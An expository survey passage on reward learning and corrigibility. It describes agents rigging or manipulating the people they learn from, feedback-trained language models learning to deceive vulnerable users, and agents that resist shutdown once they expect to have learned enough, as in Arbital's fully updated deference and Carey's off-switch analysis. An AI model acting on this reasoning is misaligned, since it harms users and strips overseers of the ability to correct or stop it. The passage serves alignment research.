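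| Same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents are sure to disagree, the standard robot knows what its mother will say but still walks over to hear it, because only her spoken answer makes the money worth 10. The trip takes five steps instead of one. When both parents would say "doctor", the robot refuses to ask, as in the cake-or-death problem, and takes the money, which is worth 5 until someone tells it otherwise.

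When the answers are independent, the robot asks the father because he is nearer. He contradicts the mother half the time, and the robot then fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Because the father's answer carries no information about the mother's, the robot averages 2.45, the same value that a fixed-mixture agent assigns to this plan.

These "true" values assume that the mother is the authority. If the father were, the needless question would look much worse. The robot would still go to the mother and take the money, although the right career was medicine, and end up with −0.5.

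### Losing under every candidate reward

Visiting the mother is also a mistake whichever career is right. Going straight to the money yields 9.9 under the banking reward and −0.1 under the medical one, while visiting the mother first yields 9.5 and −0.5. Armstrong and colleagues say a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

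The child can face the same choice. Suppose asking the mother lowers its reward by 1 in either career. If she is sure to say "banker" and the father is sure to say "doctor", the child still asks her, because the banker objective is easier to satisfy and gives it a reward of 9 instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it follows its best policy. Its expected reward function is the same under every policy, so it gains nothing by sacrificing reward to try to change it. Conversely, they prove that for any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

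Even given the converse, a riggable process need not lead to a sacrifice with the rewards it actually has. If asking the mother lowered the child's reward by more than 9, the child would ask its father, and nobody would notice a problem. But designers use reward learning because they don't know the right rewards in advance, so they will find it hard to check that their particular rewards are harmless.

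### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in chess. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins. If it plays black, its reward function gives 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because it can then get its reward by playing badly, which is much easier than winning.

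*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a more alarming case, in which an agent builds a robot that predicts how people will answer a question and then rewires them to give the opposite answer. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the rewiring doesn't change their probabilities.

Armstrong's 2015 paper already contained a stricter test, which he illustrated with a variation on cake or death. The agent knows that it will be able to make three of one thing and one of the other, and it will find out which is which before it acts. If it learns nothing about ethics, it will make three of whichever is easy, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right thing is the hard one, it will make one of that, worth 1. It therefore avoids the source, although its expected credence in each utility function would be 1/2 either way. Armstrong's remedy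 is to require that the agent's actions leave its expected credences unchanged *given any fact*:

E[P(R | fact, action)] = P(R | fact)

The chess agent fails this test. If the coin lands heads, the reward function for a white victory has probability 1 without the swap and 0 with it. A child with independent parents also fails, conditional on what each parent would say.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, and so leads to the same behaviour. For the independent parents, the equivalent uninfluenceable process assigns an even mixture of the two rewards to the worlds where they would disagree. If both would say "banker", it assigns one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward, and it does the reverse if both would say "doctor".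 After hearing "banker" from the mother, the child averages the rewards for the world where both parents would say "banker" and the world where the father would disagree, which gives exactly the banking reward.

This theorem offers only limited reassurance. The behaviour is the same, so a child following the uninfluenceable rule would still be content to ask whichever parent was nearer. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent is learning about some fact, but that fact may not be the one the designer had in mind.

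A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a related objection. Suppose a learning process always assigns probability 1 to a reward function that counts how often the human teacher smiles. No action can change that probability, so the process meets the definition, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that induce smiling. The objection seems right, because meeting the definition prevents an agent from gaining by changing its credences, but the agent may still have an incentive to change people if its reward function is bad.

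### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must maximize the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write one itself and put that in the envelope. But if it must instead maximize the function the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, the forgery doesn't help, because it provides no evidence of what the person would have written.

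In general, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and has the agent learn what the original rule would have concluded if it had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The right-hand side depends only on the environment and a policy the designer has already fixed. The comparison robot works this way, with "go straight to the mother" as its default. It takes the money immediately if it knows she would say "banker". If it doesn't know, it asks her, or asks the father if the parents are sure to agree, because he is nearer.

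What the robot can learn depends heavily on the default. If the default were to ask neither parent, the original rule would leave the robot's credences at 1/2 in every environment, whatever it heard, and it would be a fixed-mixture agent. A useful default has to let the robot find out what people want without pressuring them.

The designer must also define everything in the rule before the agent starts, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent's behaviour can affect how they modify it. Fixing the rule in advance is a serious drawback, because people often discover what is wrong with an objective only after watching an agent pursue it.

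A counterfactual agent might not respond to that discovery. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. That correction could be a considered change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that people's moral preferences shift over time and argues that AI systems should take account of legitimate shifts while perhaps ignoring others. A default policy instead excludes every change that the agent's behaviour causes, whether the agent manipulated someone or gave her a good argument.

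The main alternative is to learn a fixed hidden reward function directly, as the assistant does in an assistance game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the designer then has to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes the true reward and cannot learn from experience how people's words relate to it. The Boltzmann model does not describe answers that the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn how people update its reward function and they would update it the same way under the default policy. Both methods can require a lot of computation, and neither removes the incentive to get information by objectionable means, such as forceful interrogation.

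### Evidence from systems that learn from users

The nagging assistant resembles a language model that developers train directly on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everyone else. A designer who checked a small sample of conversations could easily miss this.

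Real users may not give low ratings to such behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with language models for their potential to disempower people, and finds that users rate conversations with that potential favourably, at least in the short term. Ratings were also above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, but well below it when the assistant appeared to have distorted users' value judgements or actions, which users often regretted. Ratings can therefore reveal some kinds of steering, but users who don't know that an assistant has misled them have no reason to rate it lower.

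Steering can also be subtle. Armstrong mentions that an agent could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or use leading questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes a benign use of such influence, in which designers train people and build interfaces so that people's comparisons fit the choice model the learning algorithm assumes, without changing their underlying reward function. If designers can make answers more informative this way, an agent that controls its own questions may be able to use similar methods to get the answers that suit it.

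### When the person changes too

An agent may influence what people want as well as what they say, in which case there may be no single fixed preference for it to uncover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by making a person's current reward function part of the state, so that the agent's actions can change it.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment and runs for more than two steps, it will always show him the theories. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

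If the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, it has no incentive to change his mind to get a better score, because it can't change what he preferred at the start. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and so keep him believing them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. A learning process can therefore be uninfluenceable and still give the system the wrong objective.

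Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, often leading the system to do nothing. They also argue that we may not be able to identify the right objective from the mathematics. Bob's numbers could equally describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music, and most people would welcome that influence.

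The learning guarantees for assistance games can also fail if preferences respond to earlier rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues calculate how large the loss can be. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person can send only two signals, and the pair succeeds when the assistant guesses her preference. Whatever preferences come up, some pair of fixed policies would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary that sees the history can always choose a preference that the two learners will get right at most half of the time, so they fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one sixth per round, however long they play. Because an adversary chooses the preferences in this proof, the result shows only that the guarantees fail in the worst case. It doesn't show that they would fail under an assistant's ordinary influence on preferences.

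Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider influence on preferences unavoidable and propose limiting it. A system would maximize its estimate of a person's well-being subject to several constraints. One is that the person should endorse what happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end. This constraint alone would be easy to rig, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what the system had done to him. Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, including limits on manipulation, but their proposal is an untested sketch. A designer would still have to decide how much influence is acceptable, without relying on preferences that the system has already shaped.

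## Why do credences stop moving, and what does the agent maximize then?

A Bayesian agent that learns only about facts it can't change should still expect its credences to settle down, however long it keeps receiving evidence, because the total movement of its credences is limited on average.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, and looking identifies the right theory only 80% of the time. The answer A raises its credence in A to 0.86, and the answer B lowers it to 0.27. If looking again only repeats the first answer, then after the first look nothing else the agent can observe is more probable under one theory than under the other. This is the condition under which averaging the reward functions loses nothing. After the answer A, the agent maximizes 0.86 times A's reward plus 0.14 times B's. It takes act a, worth 8.6, and won't give up any reward to look again.

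From here on, the agent behaves exactly like a fixed-mixture agent with weights of 0.86 and 0.14, which differ from the weights it started with. An agent with the same starting credences that happened to get the answer B would maximize a different average and take act b.

The mixture stays fixed only until a new kind of evidence turns up. Suppose the agent finds a second, independent source that is also right 80% of the time. If this source named B, the agent's credence in A would fall back to 0.6, which still favours act a, so the source is worth nothing even though it would change the agent's credences. A source that is right 95% of the time could lower the credence to 0.24, and the agent would then switch to act b. This source is worth about 0.93, so the agent would start learning again if the source cost less than that.

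An agent is *fully updated* when it has used all the evidence it can get about its objective. It may still be wrong about that objective.

### When the evidence singles out the right answer

The assistant that books Alice's flights shows how learning ends if all goes well. Alice asks for the kind of seat she prefers 80% of the time, so each order shifts the odds by a factor of 4 toward the seat she asks for. Typically, 16 of her first 20 orders are for the seat she prefers, which brings the odds to 4¹², or about 17 million to one, in favor of the right reward function. The average reward function is then almost identical to the right one. The remaining doubt would matter only if booking the wrong seat were millions of times worse under the rejected reward function than under the accepted one.

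This requires the right reward function to be among the candidates, the rival candidates to predict different behaviour, and the assistant's model of how Alice chooses to be accurate. The assistant must also keep receiving orders, which it can do here without giving anything up.

### When several reward functions fit all the evidence

Some reward functions predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it can't distinguish them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that this problem arises for any record of what someone has done. It considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same record but call for different actions. Any method that relies only on the record must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least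 one of them it is right no more than half the time, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't help.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much each kind of data leaves open. One ambiguity they describe is *potential shaping*, which replaces a reward function R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

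Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Without discounting, this could mean adding 5 whenever a robot enters the kitchen and subtracting 5 whenever it leaves. Over a long history these cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the robot started. R and R′ therefore rank all policies in the same order, and the robot loses nothing by not knowing which is right.

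Skalse and colleagues define ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A policy that is best under each remaining candidate is also best under any weighted average of them, so the agent's final credences don't affect what it should do.

A second ambiguity is more dangerous. Suppose Alice takes a bus that is late half the time, and that an on-time journey is worth 4 to her and a late one 0. Her decision to take the bus depends only on the average, 2. A reward function that gives 0 for an on-time journey and 4 for a late one has the same average, so it predicts the same decision. The ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to decide whether to book the bus, but it matters if the assistant could make the bus run on time, because that would raise the reward under one function and lower it under the other. With credence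 1/2 in each, the assistant values both kinds of journey at 2 and sees no reason to make the bus punctual, even for free.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. If an agent learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another where actions have different effects, the data may leave the reward of the affected actions essentially unconstrained. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, as the value of a bus journey does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when rewards depend only on the current state and action, an expert's behaviour in a known environment determines the reward except for a potential.

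Other evidence can narrow the ambiguity. Alice could say whether she prefers punctual buses, or the assistant could watch her on a route where the bus is late only 10% of the time. On that route, the average is 3.6 under the first reward function and 0.4 under the second. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned by watching someone in environments that differ enough will transfer, even if it is not fully identified.

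A person's mistakes can also be informative. If she always picks the better of two options, her choices reveal only how she ranks them. In the Boltzmann model, how often she picks the worse option also reveals how large the difference in reward is. Without this information, the scale of each reward function is undetermined. This doesn't matter if only one ranking is left, but an agent that still gives credence to two different rankings needs the scales to average the reward functions.

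### When the person's rationality is unknown

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An assistant that sees only behaviour has to infer both. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce what the person did.

A preference for simple explanations favours such pairs. One very simple pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. The pair we would consider reasonable needs much more detail about how people go wrong. For example, it would have to explain why seeing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more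 than what they will pay for wine.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's reward function R from its opposite, −R, because the two explanations of her behaviour are about equally simple. If an agent ends up with credence 0.5 in each, their average is zero and the agent has no reason to do anything. If its credences are 0.51 in R and 0.49 in −R, the average is 0.02R, which ranks policies as R does. The agent then acts as if it were certain of R, although it thinks there is a 49% chance that it is doing the worst thing possible.

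Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot derive from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The problem therefore looks solvable in practice, but we would still have to work out how to write the assumptions down.

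A narrower version of the problem arises when people misperceive their own experiences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who learns by trial and error which of several options is best. Suppose visits to two cafés go well with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, but she fails to notice half of the good visits. To her, the cafés seem to go well with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, so she chooses exactly as an accurate person would if those were the true probabilities. An assistant that sees only which café she visits can never change its odds between these two explanations. The first café is better either way, so the ambiguity is harmless until the assistant hears of a third café where half of all visits go well. It should recommend the new café if she is accurate and advise against it if she is not.

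Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can reveal another kind of bias, *confirmation bias*, in which a person dismisses bad experiences more readily the more she expects good ones. If the assistant arranges enough bad visits in a row to a café she already strongly favours, an accurate person will almost certainly go elsewhere, while a biased one will almost certainly return. This test can't distinguish an accurate person from one who misses half of her good visits, because both notice every bad visit. It is also unpleasant for the person, and an assistant that could ask her about her visits would usually do better.

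Alice's two ethical theories are an extreme case because neither predicts anything she will observe in the world. If no remaining arguments or intuitions bear on them, her credences will stay where they are.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Credence can also settle on a false answer. If the agent has the wrong model of how people choose, more data can make it more certain of the wrong candidate.

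*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) examines this with a person who is still learning what she likes. In each round, she asks for one of several options. The robot sees her request and picks an option, possibly a different one. She then sees how good the result is, but the robot does not.

Suppose the options are coffee, which she knows is worth 0.5 to her, and a new tea, which is worth 1 if the cup turns out well and 0 if it doesn't. The tea turns out well 70% of the time, so it is better on average. She tries the tea first, then always asks for the drink with the better average so far. The robot assumes that she already knows what she likes and that she asks for it 90% of the time, so it serves the drink she has requested most often, or her latest request if there is a tie.

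There is a 30% chance that the first cup of tea is bad. If it is, she asks for coffee, the robot serves it, and neither of them tries the tea again. The robot treats each request for coffee as independent evidence that multiplies by 9 the odds that she prefers coffee, although every such request reflects the same bad cup of tea. After one request for tea and ten for coffee, it puts those odds at about 390 million to one.

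Chan and colleagues prove that this robot can keep losing reward forever, and that a robot that accounts for her learning can avoid the loss. The second robot sometimes serves each drink regardless of what she asks for, and does so less and less often but never stops. Her averages then approach the true values, so she comes to ask for tea, and the robot can safely serve her most frequent request the rest of the time. The result requires only that she asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

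They also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. For a person who usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks at random, a robot with the correct model of her raised the total reward by 2.1, while one that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 4.0. For four of the five learning strategies they tested, help based on this assumption was worse than no help. When a robot with this assumption only watched, its estimate of the rewards was often worse after five choices than at the start.

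A rough model of how someone learns can be enough to help them. The robot trained to help the person in the first example also improved the results of three other simulated learners, although it had the wrong model of how they learned. The only one it made worse off was already learning almost optimally. Some poor learners are easy to help. Someone who repeats a choice after every success and switches after every failure does badly alone, but the robot can tell from each choice whether the previous one succeeded, so the two together can do as well as the best possible learner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know how closely real people resemble any of these simulated learners.

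Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn if it assumes only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which option is best simply by predicting that her last choice was right. But they prove that no method can always recover how much better that option is. Someone who has settled on tea behaves the same whether she likes it slightly more than coffee or far more. Knowing that she prefers tea is enough for serving her a drink, but not for deciding whether tea is worth a longer walk. If her choices instead approach those of the Boltzmann model, the observer can infer the size of the differences from how often she chooses each option, given a fixed reference point.

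### How large the errors can get

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that one ever will be outside very narrow domains. So it matters how much errors in the model affect what we infer about people's wants. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that a small bias of the wrong kind can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

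*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reassuring result, for an expert who acts on a slightly mistaken version of the true reward function. The reward function an agent learns from this expert works about as well in new environments as the expert's own behaviour does. This holds only if the expert's mistake is the same in every environment, and many human errors vary between environments.

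For example, *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who takes a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. In simulations of people with various other biases, assuming this model did far more damage than the biases did when the agent knew about them. Similarly, when Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistants with eight different models of the player, the assistants trained with models of players as reward maximizers did worst, and those trained with models combining planning and imitation of real players did best.

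### When further inquiry isn't worth its price

An agent can also stop learning while informative evidence is still available. Economists have studied this in firms that don't know how customers will respond to a price. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller who experiments optimally may still settle permanently on the wrong price.

Suppose a shop earns 0.5 a day on average at its usual price. At a higher price it would earn 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad day. If customers accept the higher price, 70% of days would be good; if they resent it, 30% would be. The shop considers the two reactions equally likely, and it can find out which is true only by charging the higher price. If each day's delay reduces the value of earnings by 10%, the best plan is to charge the higher price until bad days outnumber good ones by two. The shop then has a credence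 of 0.16 that customers accept the price. It returns to the usual price, where it learns nothing more about the higher one, so it never has a reason to try again.

If customers do accept the higher price, the probability that the shop ever gives it up is (3/7)², or about 18%. A more patient shop, for which a day's delay costs only 1%, waits until bad days lead by four and is wrong about 3% of the time. A shop that updates its credences but plans as if they would never change gives up as soon as bad days lead by one, and is wrong 43% of the time. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* proves that the estimates of a decision maker who always acts as if the latest estimate were correct can similarly converge on a false value at which further observations carry no information.

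Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extend the analysis to a broad class of problems. They show that a rational learner's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth. The best plan leads to complete learning in some problems but leaves the learner partly ignorant in others, so the shop's final mistake doesn't show that it reasoned badly.

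The foundation head's credence can get stuck before she learns anything. If she looks only one step ahead, she never buys the first 70% reliable verdict, so her credence that hens matter stays at 1% whether or not they do.

Suppose she can buy independent verdicts at $50,000 each. She could keep buying them until favourable verdicts lead by five, and then fund the campaigns, or until unfavourable ones lead by three, and then buy the nets. She would need about seven verdicts on average, and the plan is worth about 29,200 QALYs ($2.9 million) after paying for them. If hens matter, she funds the campaigns 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, she stops with a credence of about 0.08% that hens matter, which is further from the truth than when she began.

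This problem is well known in economics. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) credits Radner and Stiglitz with observing that a small amount of information is almost always worth nothing, because it rarely changes what anyone does. It adds that the promise of free information later can lead people to acquire more now. If someone promised the foundation head a free second verdict, she should pay up to $922,000 for the first. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* draws the related conclusion that someone choosing among many similar options with a limited research budget often does better to study a few properly and ignore the rest than to study them all a little.

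### Could the agent tell what has happened?

Once the credences have settled, the agent maximizes an average in all of these cases, but it can't always tell how good that average is:

| Why the credences stopped | Final credences | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence singled out the right reward function | Nearly all on one candidate | This candidate predicts behaviour best |
| Several reward functions fit all the evidence | Divided among candidates that predict the same behaviour | No available evidence would separate them |
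| The model of the person is wrong | Often nearly all on one candidate | This candidate predicts behaviour best |
| Further inquiry costs too much | Anywhere | More evidence exists, at a known price |

The shop knows that it stopped by choice, and it can state its remaining doubt and how little another trial would have to cost to be worth running. The foundation head can find her mistake by working out the value of a longer plan. An agent with several reward functions left can check that every observation it could make is equally probable under all of them, but only if it is still considering them all. Many methods avoid the ambiguity by adopting a convention that selects a single reward function, and an agent that uses one of these methods will look as if the evidence had identified that function.

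Distinguishing a correct conclusion from a confident mistake is much harder. The robot that serves coffee could notice that its predictions are slightly off, because it expects one request in ten to be a slip, and the chance of seeing none in 50 requests is only about 0.5%. But if the robot also estimates how often she slips, it will conclude that she rarely does, and its predictions will then be excellent.

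*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises the same concern about drivers with limited attention. A driver busy avoiding traffic cones may not notice a patch of ice. A method that assumes drivers notice everything can often still find a reward function that fits the driver's behaviour, such as one with a bonus for driving on ice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the more general point that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

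The agent could protect itself by considering more models of the person, such as one in which she is still learning and one in which she overlooks things. This helps when the models predict different behaviour. When they don't, the agent is no longer confidently wrong, but it can't tell which model is right. If it allows every possible planner, it again can't tell R from −R. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistant that represents its uncertainty in this way still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences. The list of candidates does limit what the agent can discover, but a longer list lets the agent see that its evidence hasn't settled the question. A designer can then look for a kind of evidence that would.

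## Does an agent that expects to finish learning still accept correction?

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people change it or switch it off. An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it, because she knows more about what she wants than it does. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason no longer applies once the assistant has learned everything it can, and that an assistant that expects to reach that point may resist correction from the start.

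Suppose Alice owns a field, and her assistant can turn it into an orchard, a meadow or a pond. The assistant considers three utility functions equally likely, one favouring each use. The right use is worth 100 and a wrong one 10, so any use it picks now has an expected value of (100 + 10 + 10)/3 = 40. We assume that no mixture of uses does better. Alice knows which use is right but would do the work less well, so leaving the field to her is worth 70. The assistant could also find out what she wants, which lowers the total value by c, and then do the work itself.

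| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now on the best compromise | 40 |
| Switch off and leave the field to Alice | 70 |
| Learn from Alice, then act | 100 − c |

If only the first two plans existed, the assistant would switch off. In Arbital's version, the agent has begun to pursue one of the three functions when its programmers move towards the off switch. It infers that this function is wrong and splits its credence between the other two. In the field example, acting would then be worth 55, so switching off would still be better. More possibilities strengthen the case for deferring. With ten possible uses for the field, acting now would be worth only 19.

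But the third plan, learning first, is better than switching off if learning reduces the total value by less than 30. Once the assistant has learned which use is right, acting is worth 100 and switching off is still worth 70, so it has no reason to defer. It doesn't need to be certain. If its credence in the most likely use is p, acting is worth 10 + 90p, which is more than 70 once p exceeds 2/3.

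Now suppose learning lowers the payoff by 10, and Alice reaches for the switch on the first day, before the assistant has learned anything. Switching off is worth 70, while staying on to learn and then act is worth 90. The assistant would therefore give up as much as 20 to keep her from the switch, even though it is still completely unsure what she wants. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind will be exactly as corrigible as one that had its final utility function from the beginning.

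That conclusion is consistent with Bayes' rule. The assistant only has to foresee that it will know whether to choose the orchard or the pond, and that it will then do the work better than Alice would. It doesn't have to foresee which one it will choose. If it could foresee its final credences, it would already hold them.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds the same incentive in an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. The agent proposes one of two possible acts, and a rational person tells it to shut off. The agent infers that this act would be harmful, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, idle for this round, and propose the other act next. The post's remedy is to let the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off". A rational person would then say "shut off" only if neither act was worth doing, so the agent would have nothing to gain by staying on.

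### Uncertainty that the agent can't resolve

A designer might try to keep the assistant deferential by giving it uncertainty that no observation can reduce. Arbital objects that removing the evidence would also remove the reason to defer. Leaving the field to Alice is worth 70 only because she would put it to the right use, so the assistant can learn which use is right from what she does.

If her behaviour doesn't depend on which use is right, she will choose the right use only one time in three. Suppose a wrong use is worth 10 whoever carries it out. Leaving the field to her is then worth (70 + 10 + 10)/3 = 30, and the assistant does better by acting on its compromise. No observation would change its credences, so it maximizes a fixed average of the three functions.

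A third case falls between these two. Alice's behaviour might be informative but take too much time or effort to learn from, for example if she would only discover what she wanted after living beside the field for years. If learning lost more than 30 in value, the assistant would switch off. But a designer can't rely on this, because a more capable assistant will probably find easier ways to learn.

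### Is it bad to end up with a fixed objective?

Rohin Shah, who has worked on assistance games, thinks it is acceptable for an assistant to end up maximizing a fixed reward function if its designers specified the learning correctly. People distrust fixed objectives because they expect designers to get them wrong, but this assistant would have taken great care to get its objective right. Shah imagines an assistant with billions of years ahead of it. It should spend a thousand years learning a single bit about the reward function if doing so has more than a one in a million chance of doubling what it achieves, because a thousand years is at most a millionth of its time.

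Shah also doesn't think that good assistants must always let people switch them off. Parents don't serve a toddler's interests by complying when it wishes, in a rage, that they were dead. The field example supports this as long as one of the three functions is right, because Alice then ends up with 90 instead of 70 if her assistant resists. A comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes a system like this as "aligned but not corrigible".

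Shah's argument depends on the agent being patient. If it discounted the future by just 0.1% a year, a delay of a thousand years would reduce the value of everything that came afterwards by 63%. The agent must also recognize that it still has something to learn. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that an agent's caution depends on how much information it expects to gain, not on how uncertain it is. That gain is limited, since an agent with three equally likely candidate reward functions can expect to gain at most 1.58 bits about which one is right, however long it keeps looking.

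Waiting for more evidence doesn't help an agent that misreads it. The robot that kept serving coffee to someone who would have preferred tea became more confident in its mistake with every request. Shah considers such errors one argument against assistance games, because a slightly wrong model of the person could produce a slightly wrong reward function, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Shah isn't sure that such small errors would be so harmful, since there is a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. If this were the only problem, Shah would still want much of the field to pursue assistance games.

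Shah's main reason for not working on them is practical. They rely on explicit probabilities over an enormous range of reward functions, and Shah thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive before anyone has good techniques for handling those probabilities. If AGI comes from scaled-up deep learning, designers can't write the uncertainty into the program, because training produces the program and constrains only its behavior on the training inputs.

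### Correction as insurance

Paul Christiano argues that uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect against a flawed learning procedure. Many researchers wanted agents to accept correction as a safeguard in case the procedure gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The safeguard is needed only if the procedure is wrong, but in that case the agent stops accepting correction when it finishes learning, which is when people would need to correct it. Someone still has to write down a procedure that gives the right answer in the end.

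The argument applies most clearly to changes in the learning rule itself. An assistant welcomes an answer that corrects its beliefs about what Alice wants, but it has no similar reason to welcome a change to the rule it uses to form them. Suppose a programmer notices that the coffee robot wrongly assumes the person already knows what she likes. The robot is almost certain that she prefers coffee, and it expects that a revised version would serve her more tea, so by its present rule it judges that the revision would make her worse off. Arbital makes the general point that an agent will by default resist changes to its learning rule, just as an agent with a fixed utility function resists changes to that function.

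Christiano still sees two ways the approach could be useful. The agent may not finish learning for a long time, or it may learn early on that people want to be able to correct it. The field example leaves out the second possibility because it assigns no value to Alice having the last word. If being overridden would lower her utility by more than 30, even a fully updated assistant should let her switch it off. But the assistant would then accept correction because it had learned this particular preference, which a faulty learning procedure might miss.

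### What a wrong sign can do

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out what happens when the program contains an error that the agent doesn't know about. A robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to believe the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ.

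A robot with this error expects the risky act to yield either 2 or 54, so it takes that act whatever the person orders. Being uncertain about θ and updating on her orders don't help, because it would make the same choice under either value of θ. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her expected reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

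Adding an off switch doesn't make the person's expected reward positive if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no reason to. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, she can order the safe act and then order a shutdown if the robot goes ahead with the risky one. Her reward is then 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The hard-coded switch stops working if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch isn't available. Carey tries two ways to remove the incentive to take that route. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including those that aren't faulty, so the person gets nothing. The other way is to compensate the robot for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even a trivial amount by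 avoiding it, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

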